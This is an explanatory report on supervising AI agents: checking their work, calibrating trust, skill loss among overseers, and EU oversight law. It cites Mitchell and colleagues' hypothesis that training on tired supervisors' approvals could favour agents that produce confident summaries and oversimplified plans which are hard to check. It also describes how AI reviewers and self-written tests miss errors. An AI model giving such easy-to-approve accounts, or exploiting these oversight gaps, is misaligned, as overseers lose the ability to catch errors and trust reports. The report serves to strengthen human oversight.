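Reading a random sample costs less than a full review. If a share r of the records is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. At an error rate of 2%, a sample of 149 has a 95% chance of containing one. If the checker notices only 70% of the errors they examine, they would notice an error in only 1.4% of records, and would need to read 213 for a 95% chance of finding one. Reading that many would take 43 minutes and cost about $36.

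Such a sample finds only three of the 20 errors on average. It mainly helps the supervisor decide whether to read the rest. If each error costs $20, a full review that catches 70% of errors saves more than it costs when more than about 1.2% of the records are wrong. A clean sample of 213 records shows only that the error rate is probably below 2%, so a full review could still be worthwhile. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.2%, the supervisor would need a clean sample of 358 records, which would cost about $60.

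Random samples often miss rare problems. If the agent merged branches of companies in only three records, a checker who reads 213 records and notices 70% of errors has a 38% chance of finding any of them. Errors may also be concentrated in one part of the work. If 15 of the 20 errors are among the 180 merges, a sample of 35 merges has a 95% chance of containing at least one, but it cannot reveal duplicates that the agent failed to merge. The supervisor should therefore sample the merged and unchanged records separately.

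### Reading everything

A full review covers every record, but it depends on one person's attention and knowledge. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 developers, reports that only 25% read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it. Of all respondents, 99.1% had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported accepting such code less often (ρ = −0.53, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). These are self-reports, and careless readers may also have bugs they never discovered.

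People who don't read AI-written code often check it just by running it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of scientists' accounts of checking such code mentioned running it, 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. The scientists' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the method they used.

### Tests that the agent did not write

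A program can apply the same check to all 1,000 records, but it finds only the problems its author thought of. If the agent writes the tests, they may repeat its misunderstanding. For example, an agent that treats all branches of a company as one customer could write a test that requires exactly one record per company, and its faulty list would pass.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, finds that AI-written tests can run and pass yet detect faults less well than tests written by people. Reading the agent's tests is not a dependable safeguard either. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) report an experiment in which 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions (statements that a program must satisfy) badly and with too much confidence. Adding plain-language explanations did not help overall.

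Tests written by other people also have gaps. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined results from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems. The 39 agents had produced 14,446 solutions that passed the benchmark's own tests, but 18.6% of these failed a stronger set. Some of the stronger tests may demand more than the task did, so the true share of wrong solutions could be lower.

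### A second automated reviewer

Shen and colleagues also tested whether an AI reviewer could find errors that the original tests had missed. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 90 code changes, 55 of them wrong, at three levels of effort. The best combination of model and effort accepted 25 of the wrong changes (45%), and the worst accepted 43 (78%). Eight of the nine combinations rejected only two to four of the 35 correct changes. However, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the task description may not have required what the failing test checked, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable.

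With Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort, the reviewer caught 53% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% of the correct ones. At the same rates on the customer list, it would flag about 67 records, 10 or 11 of them wrong. Resolving them by hand would take the supervisor 40 minutes and cost $33. If the supervisor resolved them correctly, catching those errors would save about $210, at $20 each. That is a better return than the full review, before the reviewer's fee, but the rates were measured on code and may not hold for customer records.

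Adding AI reviewers helps less if they overlook the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested pairs of reviews on 30 programs and documents with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the other model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from combining different models.

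A second reviewer also needs to know the rules the work must follow. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes tests with planted bugs that violated only the conventions of a particular field, such as how to calculate an insurance premium for part of a year. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. Each test used only five short programs, so the range is more informative than any single rate. The reviewer of the customer list should therefore receive the supervisor's briefing, but not the agent's explanation of its choices, which could lead the reviewer to make the same mistake.

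### Combining the checks

No study appears to have compared all four methods on the same agent's work. For the customer list, the figures are partly assumptions:

| Method | Supervisor's time | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading all 1,000 records | 3 hours 20 minutes | 14 of 20 errors, if the reviewer notices 70% | Plausible errors, and others when attention lapses |
| Random sample of 213 | 43 minutes | About three errors and a rough error rate | Most individual errors and many rare problems |
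| Program written from the briefing | Perhaps an hour | Every violation of the rules it covers | Errors that no rule covers, or that come from a wrong rule |
| Second AI reviewer | 40 minutes to settle its flags | About half the errors, at the rate for code | Errors that both models make |

The supervisor should write the program first, ideally before seeing the agent's list, so that the list does not influence the choice of tests. The program can test the list against the record count and the date-of-birth rule from the briefing. The second reviewer can then look for problems that require judgment, such as two branches of a company. Checking a sample of the records that neither check flagged gives some idea of how many errors remain.

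When any of these checks finds an error, the supervisor should look for its cause before correcting it, because one wrongly merged branch may mean the agent misunderstood the rule for every branch.

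## Keeping the supervisor able to supervise

Every check on an agent's work requires a supervisor who can recognize errors and is still willing to look for them. Months of delegating can weaken that ability and willingness, because the supervisor does less of the work and gets used to the agent.

### Trust and its calibration

Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. They define trust as a person's expectation that an agent will further the person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. A supervisor may trust an agent but lack the time to brief it, or distrust it and still approve its work because a deadline is close.

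Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See give examples of too much and too little trust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Trust should also have good resolution, meaning it changes noticeably when capability does, and specificity, meaning it differs between what the automation does well and what it does badly.

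Suppose the customer-list agent gets 20 of 1,000 records wrong, and 12 of those errors are among the 40 records that involve a change of surname. The agent is right 98% of the time overall, but only 70% of the time on surname changes and over 99% on everything else. A supervisor who expects 98% accuracy everywhere has calibrated trust on average, but will check surname changes far too little.

### How trust changes with use

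Trust usually falls after a failure. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) describes an experiment by Mishler and Chen in which 122 people experienced different failures of a driving system. Their trust fell significantly both when the system malfunctioned and when it asked them to take over. An AI agent may likewise lose trust by asking for help, even when it is right to ask.

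A sharp fall in trust after one failure can be reasonable. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula, estimates the failure rate after k failures in n jobs as (k + 1)/(n + 2). After 50 jobs without a failure, the estimate is 1/52, or 1.9%. If the next job fails, the estimate rises to 3.8%, and it takes another 51 successful jobs to return to 1.9%. The formula assumes that the true failure rate stays the same. Trust can return sooner if the supervisor traces the failure to a gap in the briefing and closes it. If the developer replaces the model behind the agent, the old record is less useful for predicting failures.

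Experience can improve people's calibration of trust. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, people's trust after 40 trials depended on both how reliable the automation was and how readily they trusted automation in general. But people learn this way only if they find out about failures, because a defect they don't notice looks like a success and raises their trust.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) cites research in which explicit repair efforts helped restore trust after an AI system failed. Restoring trust is useful only if the system has also improved, since an apology does not lower its error rate.

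Users' trust in AI coding tools and reliance on them tend to grow. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students' average trust in GitHub Copilot rose over ten days of use, although wrong suggestions were a main reason for trusting it less. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 61.3% of surveyed developers said their reliance on such tools had increased since they adopted them, and 14.5% said it had decreased. Surveys of users probably miss many people who stopped using the tools. These figures do not compare trust with the tools' error rates, so users could have learned that the tools deserve more trust, or they could have become complacent.

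Supervision can stay hard even with practice. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported a lighter workload but still found supervising agents mentally demanding. When asked what would make them grant agents more autonomy, they wanted more than reliability. Over half of their answers called for agents with clear limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

### Losing a skill

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, were mostly intact, although only two pilots said they even sometimes practiced with all the aids switched off. Cognitive skills were weaker. Without the flight computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and an aborted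 landing without a navigation error. The errors included these:

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who got it wrong |
|---|---|
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. Nearly all the pilots noticed something was wrong, but many did not identify the fault. When the heading indicator was faulty, 63% compared it with other instruments and 56% diagnosed the problem. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off.

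Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Following the automation closely may therefore help preserve navigation skill, though less skilled pilots may also let their minds wander more. Pilots who said they practiced handling puzzling instrument readings did no better when failures occurred. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar faults.

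The study did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so it cannot establish that automation caused their weak skills. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months and then retested them. Their cognitive skills had declined significantly, but their hand-eye skills had held up well. However, *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew an approach by hand, concludes that automation erodes fine-motor skills too.

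Medicine provides the most direct evidence about AI. During a colonoscopy, software can mark possible growths on the screen for the doctor. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a research review, describes Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers. In the three months before the centers introduced the software, the doctors found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without the software. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), but changes in the patients, the season or a wider trend could explain part of it.

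A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they had the software and 27.2% after it was removed (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had the software, but showed no significant gain or loss after it was removed.

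The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one. The software had not improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The doctors also all went through the three phases in the same order, with no control group. Neither study can distinguish a doctor who has lost the ability to see a growth from one who has stopped looking as hard.

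### Never acquiring the skill

None of those studies randomly assigned people to work with or without automation. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment that did, though it addressed a different problem, whether people learn a new skill while AI helps them. The 52 participants knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use a chat assistant built on GPT-4o.

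People who had used an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz taken without AI, compared with 67% for those who had worked without the assistant, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). It was largest on debugging questions, probably because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to resolve them. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average.

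Results also varied with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
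| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% |

Only the comparison between the two halves of the sample was randomized. People chose how to use the assistant, and the groups are tiny, so the differences in the table may partly reflect who was more curious. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what people would remember months later. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require less thought from the user, but they did not test this.

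Other evidence on learning is mixed. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, cite a meta-analysis of coding studies that found no significant effect of generative AI on learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, but people who ask for help may differ from those who don't. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and links signs of AI use in their practice to slower improvement, except among users who appeared on the rosters of elite contests. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with the software later performed better, though the study had only six doctors.

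Supervisors who are losing a skill need different help from those who never learned it. Someone who has cleaned customer lists by hand for years may need only occasional practice, but someone whose first list came from an agent needs to clean some by hand before supervising the work.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice its operators need. In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues extended this to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". Because the agent does the reasoning, its supervisor gets less practice weighing evidence. The agent also produces more text than anyone can follow, so the supervisor falls back on shortcuts such as trusting a fluent plan. Approvals then become a poor guide to whether the work is good.

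They add that developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate the next version of an agent. If tired supervisors approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favor confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful supervision even harder. This could happen without any developer intending it.

The last step is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential loop. The earlier steps have some support, but most of it concerns people who let AI do their work rather than supervise it attentively. The pilots whose minds stayed on the flight navigated better, which suggests that active supervision might preserve skill. The evidence therefore fits the narrower claim that passive supervision degrades the supervisor's skill.

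Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people judge the pages a search engine returns, whereas with an agent they must decide whether to authorize an action in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Their view may be too pessimistic, since programmers in the silent-defect experiment improved within a single session.

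### Which skills to keep

A more basic reply is that some skills are no longer worth keeping. If an agent does a task better than people do, and the work can wait when the agent fails, it matters little if its supervisor becomes slow at doing the task by hand. Maier and colleagues note that handing over work can free attention for something more important. Weak manual skills are also a poor safeguard, because people who were less accurate than an AI system tended to make its results worse.

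But supervising the work still takes some of the skills involved in doing it. Shen and Tamkin think remembering the exact syntax of code will matter less, whereas debugging, reading code and understanding its concepts remain important for catching an AI system's errors. Programming skill, but not experience with agents, was also linked to finding silent defects. For the customer list, the division might look like this:

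| Skill | Does the supervisor still need it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing database commands from memory | No | The supervisor can look them up |
| Knowing what counts as one customer | Yes | The briefing may not contain every rule |
| Predicting what a merge will change | Yes | Otherwise approval is a formality |
| Tracing an error to its cause | Yes | Correcting one record leaves the others wrong |
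| Merging records quickly by hand | Only if the job cannot wait | The supervisor may have to finish it without the agent |

### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose many ways to protect a supervisor's abilities, including regular work without AI, planted errors, rotation between tasks and enforced breaks. They draw these from research in other fields and do not test them on people who supervise agents. The evidence for each varies:

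| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Regular practice by hand | Pilots' cognitive skills fade without use, but those who reported practicing for instrument problems did no better |
| Planted errors with feedback | Programmers found more defects after seeing their results, but no comparison group went without feedback |
| Seeing the system fail during training | In a simulated plant, people who saw this checked more, though still not enough |
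| Rotation between tasks | Proposed for supervisors of AI agents |
| Limits on time spent supervising | Proposed; the decline in vigilance over a watch is a reason to expect some benefit |
| Feedback on one's own use of AI | Worked in a randomized experiment on arithmetic |

The last of these comes from Maier and colleagues, who randomly assigned 704 people to different ways of practicing fractions. Most had an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and complete answers on request. Between exercises, some saw a message about how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. The message roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and improved their scores on a later test without AI (odds ratio 1.51). For someone who would otherwise have answered 60% of the questions correctly, that is an increase to about 69%. Awarding points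 for using less help had no detectable effect.

An agent's software could give its supervisor similar feedback, such as how many approvals they gave this month without opening the log. Whether this would improve supervision is unknown, since fractions are very different from an agent's work.

Planted errors measure the supervisor's performance directly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving supervisors who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. Supervisors who fear this may learn to spot planted errors instead of real ones.

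A practice session in which the supervisor merges 50 customer records by hand takes half an hour, or $25 of their time. If the supervisor reviews one list a month with 20 errors, and each missed error costs $20, a monthly session pays for itself when it raises the share of errors caught by more than 6.25 percentage points. If each missed error costs $100, the threshold falls to 1.25 points. The session should include the difficult records, since the pilots' results suggest that judgment fades sooner than routine movements.

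### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and must enable the overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
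- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state

For systems that identify people remotely from their biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organizations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

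These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that existing EU safety law covers, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The regulation also weakened a separate duty on training. Organizations previously had to ensure that staff understood AI sufficiently, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

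An agent that cleans a customer list would probably not count as high-risk, so its supervisor could not rely on these rules. Even where they apply, the duty on automation bias is weak, because the provider must help people stay aware of the bias but need not show that they catch errors. In Skitka's experiments, reminding people to verify did not reduce errors. The requirement for a safe stop is more concrete, because a provider can test it.

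### Blame without control

A law or a company can name a responsible person without giving that person the means to prevent harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France 447, where the pilots' errors followed from a situation that the automation had helped create.

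An operator who is close to a failure can still be at fault. The operator in the Tempe crash was watching television, but Uber had also removed safeguards. Elish's argument is a reason to examine the company's decisions as closely as the operator's, because the person at the controls is the easiest to blame.

Permission prompts could create the same problem with AI agents. Each approval leaves a record that the supervisor authorized the action, even if the prompt did not show what the action would do.

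Responsibility should therefore depend on what the supervisor could see, understand and stop, and how much time they had. A company might give a supervisor ten minutes to approve the finished customer list. At 12 seconds a record, they could check 50 of the 1,000 records and would, on average, catch fewer than one of the 20 errors. Whoever set the ten-minute limit is at least partly responsible for the errors that remain.
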